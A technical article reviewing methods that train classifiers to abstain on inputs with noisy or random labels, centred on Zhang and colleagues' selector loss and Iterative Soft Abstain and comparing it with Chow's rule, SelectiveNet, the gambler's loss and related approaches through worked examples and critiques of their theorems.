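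"Uninformative" is therefore a relative term here. With $\lambda=0.1$, the noise rates are 0.20 and 0.30, and the best predictor is right about 70% of the time on inputs that the model classes as uninformative, which many users would still find useful.

The hidden variable $z$ can also differ between cases with identical inputs, such as two patients with the same records, and no selector could tell such cases apart. A selector can learn at most whether $z=1$ is more likely than not. Zhang and colleagues' "ground truth selector" $g^*$ uses this criterion, accepting an input when $P(z=1\mid x)>\frac12$, which is the same as a noise rate below one quarter.

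They attribute the coin tosses to human annotators facing examples that are hard to classify and to market prices that move almost at random. The method uses only the recorded labels and can't distinguish annotation errors from random outcomes, so it suits problems where the recorded label is what actually happened.

### A loss that weights the two kinds of mistake

If somebody revealed $z$, training a selector would be ordinary classification with $z$ as the label. Zhang and colleagues replace $z$ with something observable, namely whether the predictor's output matches the recorded label. Writing $g=1$ for accept and $g=0$ for reject, the selector loss over $n$ training cases is

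$$R_n(g;f,\beta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\beta\,\mathbb 1\{f(x_i)\ne y_i\}\,g(x_i)+\mathbb 1\{f(x_i)=y_i\}\,\big(1-g(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The selector's loss is $\beta$ when it accepts a wrong prediction, 1 when it rejects a right one, and 0 otherwise.

To see what this loss rewards, take a single input and let $q$ be the probability that the predictor is right there. Accepting the input costs $\beta(1-q)$ on average and rejecting it costs $q$. Accepting is cheaper when $\beta(1-q)<q$, which rearranges to

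$$q>\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ the cutoff is one half, which is far too low because a label chosen by coin toss matches the prediction half the time. For the best predictor, $q=\frac12+\frac12P(z=1\mid x)$, so the condition $P(z=1\mid x)>\frac12$ is the same as $q>\frac34$. Setting $\beta=3$ puts the cutoff at three quarters, and Zhang and colleagues recommend this value.

### The same cutoff as Chow's rule

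The cutoff $\beta/(1+\beta)$ equals the $1-d$ of Chow's rule when

$$d=\frac{1}{1+\beta},$$

so $\beta=3$ corresponds to a rejection cost of one quarter. The "ground truth" selector is Chow's rule with $d=\frac14$.

Zhang and colleagues describe their loss as quite different from the classic one, which "penalizes all unselected data equally". Soen, Husain and colleagues, in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, similarly describe the predominant approach as changing the loss so that a rejection is penalized less than a wrong prediction. But for a given predictor, the selector is the same under both losses, even though Chow's loss is $d$ for every rejection and the selector loss is 1 for rejecting a right prediction and 0 for rejecting a wrong one.

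To check this, let $w$ be 1 if the predictor is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right. The selector loss for that case is

$$\beta wg+(1-w)(1-g)=(1+\beta)\Big[\,wg+\frac{1}{1+\beta}(1-g)\Big]-w.$$

The expression in square brackets is Chow's loss with $d=1/(1+\beta)$. The last term, $w$, does not depend on the selector. With $\beta=3$ the four possible cases are:

| Prediction | Selector's decision | Selector loss | Chow's loss, $d=\frac14$ | Four times Chow's loss, minus 1 if wrong |
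|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | reject | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| wrong | accept | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | reject | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The identity holds for every training case, not just on average, so in any set of selectors, the one with the lowest selector loss also has the lowest Chow loss. The two losses would differ if they were also used to train the predictor, because $w$ depends on the predictor, but Zhang and colleagues train the predictor with a separate loss.

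They also argue that in ordinary selective prediction a human expert has to specify the balance between coverage and accuracy, whereas their method derives it from the data. This is only partly true, because their method still depends on a cutoff that they chose without considering how much harm an error would do. The noise-rate cutoff of one quarter comes from the definition of $g^*$, which splits inputs at $P(z=1\mid x)=\frac12$. If they had split at 0.8, the "ground truth" would have been a noise rate below 0.10.

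Suppose errors in a hospital are so harmful that it assigns a loss of 1 to an error and only 0.05 to a rejection. With noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, Chow's rule rejects every patient, for an average loss of 0.05. The selector $g^*$ accepts the less noisy half and rejects the rest, for an average loss of $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.05=0.075$. It correctly identifies the informative inputs, but the hospital would have a lower average loss if it rejected every patient.

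The noise gap makes the choice of $d$ easier. If no input has a noise rate between 0.10 and 0.40, every cutoff in that range gives the same selector, so an expert doesn't have to decide whether $d$ should be 0.2 or 0.3. The experiments don't test this. They rank inputs by the selector's score and either evaluate the ranking itself or accept a share that the researchers chose in advance, so the selector never determines how many inputs to accept.

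### Which weights work

The best predictor is right with probability $\frac34+\frac\lambda2$ on informative inputs and $\frac34-\frac\lambda2$ on uninformative ones. For the selector to accept informative inputs, accepting must cost less than rejecting there:

$$\beta\Big(\frac14-\frac\lambda2\Big)<\frac34+\frac\lambda2
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta<\frac{3+2\lambda}{1-2\lambda}.$$

For it to reject uninformative inputs, accepting must cost more:

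$$\beta\Big(\frac14+\frac\lambda2\Big)>\frac34-\frac\lambda2
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta>\frac{3-2\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.3$ the lower limit is $2.4/1.6=1.5$ and the upper limit is $3.6/0.4=9$. In Chow's terms, $d$ must lie between 0.10 and 0.40, which matches the middle row of the table in the earlier worked example. The average costs for three values of $\beta$ show what happens inside and outside the range:

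| $\beta$ | Cutoff for $q$ | Cleaner half ($q=0.9$): accept / reject | Noisier half ($q=0.6$): accept / reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.60 | accepts everything |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.90 | 1.20 / 0.60 | accepts the cleaner half |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 4.00 / 0.60 | rejects everything |

At $\beta=1$ the selector wrongly accepts the noisier half, because the predictor is right on 60% of it, which is more than half. At $\beta=10$ the selector rejects both halves, the cleaner one by a small margin.

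The range of $\beta$ that works narrows as the gap $\lambda$ shrinks. At $\lambda=0.1$ it runs from about 2.3 to 4, and both ends approach 3 as $\lambda$ approaches zero. So $\beta=3$ works for any gap, which makes it a sensible default when the noise rates are unknown.

It also gives the two kinds of sorting mistake the same penalty. Accepting an uninformative input gives a loss of $\frac34+\frac{3\lambda}{2}$, while rejecting it gives $\frac34-\frac\lambda2$, a difference of $2\lambda$. Wrongly rejecting an informative input also adds $2\lambda$.

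The published paper reports using $\beta=3$ throughout, but its lists of settings give 10 for one image dataset and 30 for all the real-world datasets. A weight of 30 puts the cutoff at about 0.97, or a rejection cost of about 0.03. With noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, a selector trained this way and cut at its usual threshold would accept nothing. It may still rank the cleaner inputs above the noisier ones, and the experiments measure ranking. This probably explains why the results seemed stable when $\beta$ changed.

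### The first theorem: recovering the selector

The first theorem concerns a selector $\hat g$ that minimizes the selector loss on $n$ training cases, given a predictor $\hat f$. It assumes that

- the data come from the model above, with noise gap $\bar\lambda$;
- the set $\mathcal F$ of possible predictors contains $f^*$, and the set $\mathcal G$ of possible selectors contains $g^*$;
- $\beta$ lies in the workable range, a little inside its ends, and is at most 10;
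- $\hat f$ differs from $f^*$ on at most a share $\varepsilon/(8\beta)$ of all inputs, or on at most a share $\varepsilon/(8\beta\alpha)$ of the informative ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

If the sample is large enough, namely

$$n\ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{32\beta^2\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\bar\lambda\,\varepsilon},\ \frac{24\beta\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

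$$R(\hat g;f^*,\beta)-R(g^*;f^*,\beta)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the average selector loss over all inputs. In words, enough data and a good enough predictor give a selector whose loss is almost as low as that of the ideal one. The sizes $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are finite here to keep the statement short, and an appendix extends the result to many infinite sets.

A low loss matters because it means that few inputs are on the wrong side. At $\beta=3$, each wrongly sorted input adds at least $2\bar\lambda$ to the expected loss, so

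$$P(\hat g(x)\ne g^*(x))\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2\bar\lambda}.$$

Zhang and colleagues state a looser version, $4\varepsilon(1+2\bar\lambda)/\bar\lambda$, because they use a bound that holds for other values of $\beta$ too.

Suppose the gap is 0.3, there are a million candidate selectors and at most a million candidate predictors, and the aim is to sort at least 95% of inputs correctly, with $\delta=0.05$. The tighter inequality allows $\varepsilon=0.03$, and the theorem then requires about 540,000 training cases. It also requires a predictor that differs from the best one on at most $0.03/24$, or about one in 800, of all inputs. With the looser bound, the limit is closer to one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues summarize the condition as "any reasonably good predictor", but it is stricter than that phrase suggests. These are worst-case figures, and a real problem may need much less, but they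 show that the theorem assumes a predictor already close to the best one.

The required sample grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the excess loss takes twice as much data. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 analysis of rejection by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, which doesn't assume a noise gap and where halving the error takes four times as much data. They also prove that in the worst case every method needs at least on the order of $\log|\mathcal G|/(\bar\lambda\varepsilon)$ cases, so the selector's part of the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

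The theorem allows uninformative inputs whose labels are pure coin tosses, even if they make up most of the data. Nobody can learn $f^*$ on such inputs, so the last assumption also allows a predictor that is accurate only on the informative ones. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a predictor, but their proof requires a number of cases that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. In the hardest setting, training the predictor therefore cancels out the selector's gain in speed.

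A guarantee about the share of all inputs sorted correctly can also be weak when informative inputs are rare. If only 5% are informative, a selector that rejects everything still sorts 95% correctly. For the guarantee to be useful in such cases, the allowed error must be much smaller than $\alpha$, which requires a correspondingly larger sample.

The noise gap seems the hardest assumption to justify. If the noise rate varies smoothly across inputs, from below one quarter to above it, some inputs must have rates arbitrarily close to one quarter, so the gap is zero and the theorem gives no finite sample size. This happens even in a motivating example in the paper, a price spread that becomes easier to predict as it moves away from zero. For a fixed accuracy in sorting, the required sample grows with $1/\bar\lambda^2$, so reducing the gap from 0.3 to 0.03 raises it from 540,000 cases to 54 million.

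The lack of a gap matters less in practice than this suggests. An input with a noise rate just above one quarter adds almost the same loss whether the selector accepts or rejects it, so a selector that misjudges many such inputs can still have a loss close to the minimum. Without a gap, the selector is no longer guaranteed to find the true dividing line, but the line's exact position has little effect on the loss.

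The assumption that $\mathcal G$ contains $g^*$ can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the informative inputs lie in two separate regions, but the selector can only separate inputs with one straight line. However many cases it is trained on, it will either accept uninformative inputs or reject informative ones, and no label in the training data marks these as mistakes.

### The second theorem: retraining the predictor

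Once there is a selector, it can also help the predictor. The second theorem analyses three steps on the same data:

1. Train a predictor $\hat f$ on all cases by minimizing its number of errors.
2. Train a selector $\hat g$ on that predictor's mistakes, with $\beta=3$.
3. Train a new predictor $\tilde f$ only on the cases that $\hat g$ accepts.

It keeps the earlier assumptions about the data and about $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$, but also requires $\lambda(x)<\frac12-h$ for some $h>0$. The noise rate is then always below $\frac12-\frac h2$, so every label carries at least a slight signal. This excludes the pure coin tosses that the first theorem allows. If

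$$n\ge 64\max\left\{\frac{\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\bar\lambda^2\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{h^2\varepsilon}\right\},$$

the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$P(\hat f\ne f^*)\le\varepsilon,\qquad P(\hat g\ne g^*)\le4\varepsilon,\qquad P(\tilde f\ne f^*\mid g^*=1)\le\frac{h^2\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

The bound on $\hat f$ implies only that $\hat f$ differs from $f^*$ on at most a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the informative inputs. Retraining would thus multiply this limit by $h^2$. With noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, $h$ can be almost 0.2, which makes the new limit about 25 times smaller.

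Noisy cases make it hard to tell good predictors from bad ones, so the new predictor should learn faster from the cases that remain after a selector removes the noisy ones.

But the proof in the paper doesn't establish the factor $h^2$. For the retrained predictor, it relies on a supporting theorem whose bound is only $\varepsilon/\alpha$. This gap is more than an algebra slip, because the selector may be wrong on up to a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of all inputs, and some of those may be informative inputs that it rejected. The new predictor never trains on them and may get every one wrong, and these errors alone could exceed $h^2\varepsilon/\alpha$. A more accurate selector would repair the argument, but training it would require more data than the theorem states.

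This also affects Zhang and colleagues' claim that the steps can be repeated. They propose replacing $\hat f$ with $\tilde f$, training another selector, and continuing, and argue that the procedure converges because each new predictor is accurate enough for the first theorem. Their argument uses the bound with $h^2$. With $\varepsilon/\alpha$ in place of $h^2$, a second round is not guaranteed to improve on the first. Retraining may well help in practice, which the experiments examine separately, but the theorem as proved gives limited support for it.

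### The algorithm for neural networks

Minimizing a count of errors exactly is infeasible for a neural network. For simpler models, such as support vector machines, one can replace the count with a smoother loss and solve that problem exactly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method this way on artificial two-dimensional data. For neural networks, they propose *Iterative Soft Abstain* (ISA).

Both functions now output a number between 0 and 1. The predictor's output $\hat f(x)$ is the probability it assigns to label 1 (the other label is 0), and the selector's output $\hat g(x)$ is a score for accepting the input. ISA starts with a random predictor and a random selector, then repeats three steps.

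**Update the predictor**, giving each case a weight equal to its selector score. The predictor lowers

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\hat g(x_i)\Big[y_i\log\hat f(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\hat f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, with each case weighted by its score, so a case scored 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a case scored 1.

The method marks each case as right or wrong, setting $z_i=1$ if the predictor's likelier label matches the recorded one and $z_i=0$ otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call $z_i$ the pseudo-informative label because it stands in for the hidden $z$.

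**Update the selector** on those marks by lowering

$$-\sum_i\Big[z_i\log\hat g(x_i)+\beta(1-z_i)\log\big(1-\hat g(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the predictor is right with probability $q$ at some input, the score that minimizes this loss there is

$$\hat g=\frac{q}{q+\beta(1-q)}.$$

The score exceeds one half exactly when $q$ exceeds $\beta/(1+\beta)$, so the smoother loss keeps the cutoff of the original. With $\beta=3$, inputs with a noise rate of 0.10 score 0.75 and inputs with a noise rate of 0.40 score 0.33. The abstention in training is therefore quite soft. The noisier half still has almost a third of the total weight, whereas it has none in the second theorem.

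In the version that Zhang and colleagues test, the predictor first trains alone for five or ten passes through the data. They average each case's mark over the last ten passes, so a case the predictor got right in seven of them has a mark of 0.7. They average the weights in the same way. A variant called ISA-V2 puts the predictor and selector in one network with shared layers and uses a *focal loss*, which reduces the influence of cases that the selector already scores well. The focal loss changes the scores but, again, not the cutoff.

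Neither theorem applies to ISA. Zhang and colleagues note in their conclusion that ISA minimizes cross-entropy instead of the number of errors, and that it takes small gradient steps instead of finding the true minimum. The first theorem also needs an accurate predictor from the start, while ISA has to train one along the way, and the weight of 30 used on the real-world datasets is above that theorem's limit of 10. The second theorem covers only accepting or dropping a case, while ISA uses fractional weights.

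The size of the network matters too. Zhang and colleagues stress that the first theorem holds even if the predictor and selector train on the same data, as they do in ISA. But if a network can memorize any set of labels for its $n$ training cases, $|\mathcal F|$ is at least $2^n$ and $\log|\mathcal F|$ at least $0.69n$. With $\beta=3$, the theorem would then require $n$ to be at least $50n/\varepsilon$, which is impossible for any useful $\varepsilon$.

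### How early mistakes can persist

ISA trains the predictor and the selector on each other's output. The predictor's training gives the most weight to cases that the selector scores highly, and the selector learns to give high scores to cases that the predictor gets right. This helps if the early predictor is roughly correct, but if it is wrong about a whole group of informative inputs, the loop can prevent it from correcting the error.

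Suppose 90% of patients are adults, for whom a high reading on a test means illness, and 10% are children, for whom it means health. The noise rate is 0.10 in both groups. The early predictor learns the adults' rule and applies it to everyone. Its predictions therefore match the labels for 90% of adults and 10% of children. With $\beta=3$, the selector moves towards a score of 0.75 for adults and 0.036 for children. In the next round, each child counts about a twentieth as much as an adult, and the children's share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

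Giving all children with the same record the same weight does not change which label fits them best, so a flexible predictor that trained for long enough would still learn their rule. But training stops after a limited number of passes, and the children now have very little influence on each step, so the predictor may not learn the rule in time. If the predictor can only use one rule for everybody, it will never correct the mistake, though the theorems exclude that case by assuming that $\mathcal F$ contains $f^*$. If the selector dropped rejected cases completely, the predictor would have no children to learn from.

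The rejected children are just as predictable as the adults, but the selector treats them as uninformative because this predictor fails on them. With a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 0.10, the result could still look like a success. One way to check for this error is to train a separate predictor on the rejected cases alone and see whether it does better than chance on new cases of the same kind.

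Memorization has the opposite effect. If the predictor memorizes the coin-toss labels of some uninformative inputs, their scores rise towards 1, although the correct score is 0.25. The higher scores give those inputs more weight, which leads the predictor to fit their labels even more closely. If it eventually makes no errors on the training data, every mark is 1 and the selector learns to accept everything. Marking each case with a predictor that had not trained on it would avoid this, but ISA marks the same cases the predictor trains on.

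Averaging over ten passes should help against memorization. A network tends to learn the general pattern before it memorizes individual labels, so its early errors on random labels stay in the average for a while. In a test on one image dataset, the plain algorithm's results varied widely between runs, and the averaged version's results varied much less. But averaging doesn't help with the children, because the predictor is wrong about them in all ten passes.

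## Other ways to train a classifier to reject

ISA evaluates the classifier with a second model, or at least a second score. A simpler design gives the classifier one more output. A network that sorts images into ten classes then has eleven outputs that always sum to 1, and it rejects an image when the eleventh is the largest. No training image has the label "reject", so the loss has to include an incentive to use that output.

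### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, proposed a loss that does this. Let $r$ be the reject output and $p_j$ the output for the recorded label $j$. The loss for one case is

$$L=(1-r)\,H+\alpha\log\frac{1}{1-r},\qquad H=-\log\frac{p_j}{1-r}.$$

$H$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, computed after leaving out the reject output and rescaling the other outputs to sum to 1. As probability moves into the reject output, the factor $1-r$ shrinks this error and the second term adds a penalty. The size of the penalty is set by $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the share $\alpha$ in Zhang and colleagues' model.

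Raising $r$ slightly saves $H$ and costs $\alpha/(1-r)$, so training pushes probability into the reject output whenever

$$(1-r)\,H>\alpha.$$

A high training error $H$ therefore makes the network reject. As $r$ grows, the left side shrinks, and $r$ stops growing at $1-\alpha/H$. If $H$ is below $\alpha$ from the start, $r$ falls towards zero.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and there are ten classes. For a group of images with random labels, the network does best by spreading its probability evenly, unless it memorizes individual images. That gives $H=\log 10\approx2.30$ and $r\approx0.57$. Each class gets about 0.04, so the network rejects. For a clear image whose recorded label gets probability 0.95, $H$ is about 0.05, so the network answers.

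The right penalty depends on the number of classes. With two classes, assigning each a probability of one half gives $H=0.69$, so the network would never reject an input if the penalty were 1. In the earlier example with noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, the penalty $\alpha$ must be between about 0.17 and 0.42 for the network to answer the cleaner half and reject the noisier half. Thulasidasan and colleagues first train without abstention, then start $\alpha$ well below the current error and raise it in steps.

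The loss also provably never pushes the recorded label's output down, so the network keeps learning from images it currently rejects, though more slowly.

### Smudges and monkeys

Their tests of rejection use STL-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. In the first test, they randomized the labels of 10% of the training images and added a smudge to each. They gave the network no explicit information about what the smudge meant. Still, most of the test images it rejected had a smudge (high precision), and it rejected most of the smudged images (high recall).

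In the second test, Thulasidasan and colleagues randomized the labels of all the monkeys in the training data, and the network then rejected about 80% of the 800 monkeys in the test set. These images had no artificial mark, so the network had to learn to recognize monkeys without usable labels for them. A third test, with blurred images instead of smudged ones, gave a similar result.

The network makes these rejections at prediction time, having learned them only from noisy training labels. Whether they are good depends on what the random labels represent. A smudged truck is still recognizable, and when Thulasidasan and colleagues removed the smudge from an image, the network labeled it correctly. Rejecting smudged images makes sense if the smudge marks random outcomes, but not if it marks the work of a careless annotator.

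Late in training, the network began to memorize the noise, which undermines rejection. Once it has memorized an image's random label, $H$ drops below $\alpha$ and the probability on the reject output falls toward zero. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty and unlimited training, the share of rejected training cases tends to either 0 or 1. The network rejects usefully only during part of training, so the result depends on when training stops and how the penalty changes before then.

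### Were Zhang and colleagues first?

Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to study models that are robust to label noise at inference, and the first to study data of which some or even most is uninformative and must be discarded at test time. In the same sentence as the claim about label noise, they cite the 2019 paper as an example of training with noisy labels.

That account leaves out the smudge and monkey tests, in which the 2019 network had already learned to reject inputs at prediction time, so the first claim is too strong. Zhang and colleagues even use artificial tests similar to the monkey test. They randomize the labels of a recognizable group of images, such as the digits 5 to 9, and check whether the selector finds that group.

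The second claim is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "most". In the 2019 paper, smudged images and monkeys each made up a tenth of the data, while uninformative images usually make up half or more in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The 2019 paper also has no model of how the noisy data arise, and therefore no definition of the inputs that should be rejected and no theorem about how many examples a network needs to find them. Zhang and colleagues' real contribution is to supply the model, the definition and the theorem.

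Both methods are heuristics, though, and memorization can make them fail. Zhang and colleagues do not test ISA against the deep abstaining classifier, which would have been a useful comparison.

### What each loss asks of its user

Other methods also train prediction and rejection together, but they minimize different things and require different choices from the user.

**SelectiveNet** asks for a coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare two students who will have to answer five of ten exam questions. One studies the five easiest topics and the other studies all ten, and the first will probably do better. In the same way, a network might do better if it trains for the share of inputs it will have to answer. Theirs has a prediction head $f$ and a selection head $g$ on a shared body, and minimizes

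$$\text{selective risk}+\lambda\,\max(0,\;c-\text{coverage})^2,$$

where $c$ is the target coverage and $\lambda$ is 32 in their experiments. During training, a third head predicts the label of every case, with half of the total weight. Without it, the network would settle on an easy fraction of the data before it had learned useful features, and would then overfit the wrong subset. This is close to the way ISA can get stuck on an early mistake.

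The coverage is hard to choose when nobody knows how many inputs are informative. In the earlier case, 80% of labels are coin tosses and the rest have a noise rate of 0.05. If a user asks for 70% coverage, the network must make predictions on many inputs whose labels are coin tosses, and the lowest possible selective risk rises from 0.05 to 0.37.

**The gambler's loss** asks for a payoff. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. The network splits a budget of 1 into a bet $b_i$ on each class and a reserve $r$. A winning bet returns $o$ times the stake and the reserve keeps its value, so training maximizes the average of

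$$\log(o\,b_j+r)$$

for the recorded label $j$. With two labels, the best strategy is easy to work out. If the likelier label has probability $p$, the gambler bets only when $p>1/o$, and then keeps a reserve of

$$r=\frac{o(1-p)}{o-1}.$$

With $o=1.5$, the reserve is 0.30 of the budget at a noise rate of 0.10 and all of it at 0.40. Betting starts at Chow's cutoff with $d=1-1/o$, so a payoff of 4/3 matches Zhang and colleagues' $\beta=3$. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the payoff must lie between 1 and the number of classes to be useful. With two classes, this means $d$ must be below one half, which is also Chow's limit.

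In practice, the user also sets a threshold on the reserve afterwards, using validation data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses the same loss but instead accepts an input when $o$ times the largest bet exceeds the reserve. With two labels and $o=1.5$, this stricter rule requires $p$ above 0.8 instead of 0.67.

Ziyin and colleagues note that one can calculate the best reserve from the class probabilities without training a network to predict it. They think the loss is useful because it helps the network learn better internal features.

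**Self-adaptive training** (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) requires neither a rejection cost nor a target coverage. Each training case's target starts as the recorded label. After a warm-up, every pass replaces a tenth of the target with the network's current prediction. If the network keeps giving a recorded label a probability of 0.2, the target for that label falls from 1 to about 0.48 in ten passes. For selective classification, the network has an extra output, whose target is the amount the recorded label's target has lost. The user chooses the length of the warm-up and the speed of the updates, and sets a rejection threshold later.

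Like ISA, the method relies on the network's early predictions and can therefore entrench an early mistake. Huang and colleagues apply it to both noisy labels and rejection, but treat these as separate problems. In the noisy-label problem, the test data are clean and the network answers every input.

**RISAN** requires a value for Chow's rejection cost $d$. Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) train a two-class network on a smooth version of Chow's loss and prove that Chow's rule minimizes it. They object that SelectiveNet doesn't let the data decide how much to reject. The objection is partly fair. SelectiveNet's target coverage $c$ is only a minimum, but the loss doesn't penalize lowering coverage to that minimum, so training encourages the network to reject even inputs with a small chance of error.

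In one of their illustrations, they scattered 1,000 points over a square, flipped labels at random in a band around a curved class boundary, and trained a network with $d=0.25$. The network learned to reject points along the curve. This is another example of a network learning from noisy labels where not to predict, and it came two years before Zhang and colleagues' preprint.

The table below uses the example where half of the inputs have a noise rate of 0.10 and the other half have 0.40. The last column gives the values for which an ideally trained model would separate the two halves. For the gambler's loss, separating them means betting only on the cleaner half.

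| Method | What the user supplies | Values that separate the halves |
|---|---|---|
| Selector loss of Zhang and colleagues | weight $\beta$ of an accepted error | 1.5 to 9 |
| Deep abstaining classifier | penalty $\alpha$ on the reject output | about 0.17 to 0.42 |
| SelectiveNet | target coverage $c$ | 0.50 |
| Gambler's loss | payoff $o$ of a correct bet | about 1.11 to 1.67 |
| Self-adaptive training | warm-up and update speed | none; needs a threshold afterwards |
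| RISAN | rejection cost $d$ | 0.10 to 0.40 |

Only SelectiveNet requires knowing how common informative inputs are. Setting the weights, penalties, payoffs and costs in the other methods instead requires a rough estimate of how noisy the informative and uninformative groups are, and most of these parameters work across a wide range of values.

### The gambler's loss with wrong training labels

A sequel to *Deep Gamblers*, *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), applies the same loss to corrupted training labels. If the payoff is low enough, a case whose label looks random is not worth a bet. The network puts its whole budget in reserve there and stops learning from the case. (The paper's introduction to the loss has the effect of the payoff the wrong way round, but its theorems and experiments agree that a lower payoff means more abstention.)

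In one demonstration, 80% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits were wrong. A network trained with the ordinary loss eventually fitted every training label and got 19% of the test digits right. When trained with the gambler's loss, the network fitted only about 30% of the training labels and got 76% of the test digits right.

The loss alone is less reliable than this suggests. In the paper's main comparison on CIFAR-10, with half of the labels corrupted, it reached 40.6% test accuracy, against 41.1% for the ordinary loss. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when the payoff was adjusted for each case during training, and to 48.3% when training stopped before memorization began.

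The stopping rule works because the training loss levels off for a while before the network starts to memorize the wrong labels. With a share $\rho$ of labels corrupted, the plateau should be near

$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)+\rho\log(o-1),$$

and test accuracy is highest there. On the digits with half of the labels corrupted, training stopped after about 18 passes with 98.0% test accuracy. Stopping according to accuracy on held-out images took about 115 passes and gave 79.7%. The drawback is that the formula requires the corruption rate.

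The network also kept larger reserves for mislabelled training images than for correctly labelled ones. The reserve depends only on the image, and the images to mislabel were chosen at random, so a mislabelled seven looks like any other seven. The network can only have distinguished them by responding to particular images it had trained on, which doesn't help with a new seven. The reserves can therefore help identify training labels to check, as the paper suggests, but not future inputs to reject. The smudges were different because they could also appear on new images.

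### Giving the selector labels of its own

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2026) uses disagreement between policies to determine which inputs to reject, whereas the methods so far use errors or doubtful labels. A policy here chooses a treatment for each patient or customer. The method first finds a set of policies that are all close to the best, then allows abstention where they disagree. An abstention earns the value of a random guess plus a small bonus, so the bonus takes the place of Chow's $d$.

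A simulator can provide more direct labels for training a classifier to reject, because whoever runs it knows how much evidence each case contains. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to train a selector for a problem in biology. Two tiny membrane bubbles may be joined by a thin neck or fully separate, and a two-dimensional video often doesn't show which. The simulator produces 64-frame sequences, each with a known level of ambiguity that adds noise and hides the neck. The researchers label a sequence ambiguous when that level is 0.75 or more.

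CHASE has two competing predictors of the next frame, one for joined bubbles and one for separate ones. The one with the smaller error decides the answer, and a small gap between their errors suggests weak evidence. The selector learns from a target that is 1 if the answer was wrong, 0.62 if it was right but the sequence was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise. This target addresses the main weakness of training a selector only on the predictor's mistakes, which is that lucky guesses count as successes.

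Jhawar and colleagues tested the ambiguity labels separately from the competing predictors on ten simulated datasets. These are the results at a target coverage of 80%:

| Predictor | Selector learns from | Rejected sequences that were ambiguous | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ensemble | errors | 35.2% | 4.4% |
| ordinary ensemble | errors and ambiguity | 35.1% | 4.4% |
| competing predictors | errors | 41.6% | 4.0% |
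| competing predictors | errors and ambiguity | 63.4% | 4.6% |

The extra labels made no difference for the ordinary ensemble, apparently because its outputs contained too little information about ambiguity for the selector to use. About 35% of the sequences the selector rejected were ambiguous. The published figures imply that a little over a quarter of all sequences were ambiguous, so this is not much better than rejecting at random. With the competing predictors, the same labels raised the ambiguous share of rejected sequences from 41.6% to 63.4%. Selective risk did not improve, and in a related test a selector trained on shuffled ambiguity labels had a slightly lower risk than one trained on the real labels.

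The selector learned to find the sequences that the simulator's designers called ambiguous, which are not quite the same as the ones the predictor gets wrong. When the competing predictors had to answer every sequence, they were right on 87% of the ambiguous ones. Those sequences are harder than average but far from uninformative, and Chow's rule would reject them as a group only if the rejection cost were below about 0.13.

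Real videos don't come with ambiguity labels, so the selector has to learn from simulated data and still work on real videos. Jhawar and colleagues tried a version of CHASE, without retraining, on 11 real pairs whose true state they knew from three-dimensional images. It answered eight, all correctly, and rejected three, including the only separate pair, which it would otherwise have called joined. However, always answering "joined" would have been wrong only once, because ten of the 11 pairs were joined, and the researchers had already looked at these pairs while developing the method.

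## Does a learned selector beat plain confidence?

The simplest alternative to these methods is an ordinary classifier that rejects an input when its confidence, the highest class probability it outputs, is low. It needs no selector, reject output or special loss. Zhang and colleagues included this baseline throughout their experiments, and it came closer to ISA than most of the specialized methods did.

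### Why confidence can work, and why it can fail

Ordinary training with cross-entropy pushes the network's output toward the posterior probability of the label, which gives the lowest average loss at each input. The best output is therefore 0.5 where coin tosses decided the labels and 0.95 where 95% of the labels are positive. The random labels lower the network's confidence on the inputs it should reject, even though nobody has marked which inputs are informative.

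A learned selector can beat plain confidence only where confidence is a bad estimate of $q$, the probability that the predictor is right. The target score for ISA's selector always rises with $q$, so it ranks inputs in the same order as $q$. If the fit were perfect, the classifier's confidence would equal $q$, and the two methods would accept the same inputs at any given coverage.

Memorization makes confidence a bad estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct. A network that has memorized random labels can't predict the label of a new uninformative input, but its outputs tend to stay extreme. It may assign a probability of 0.99 to an arbitrary label, which makes the uninformative input look as certain as an informative one.

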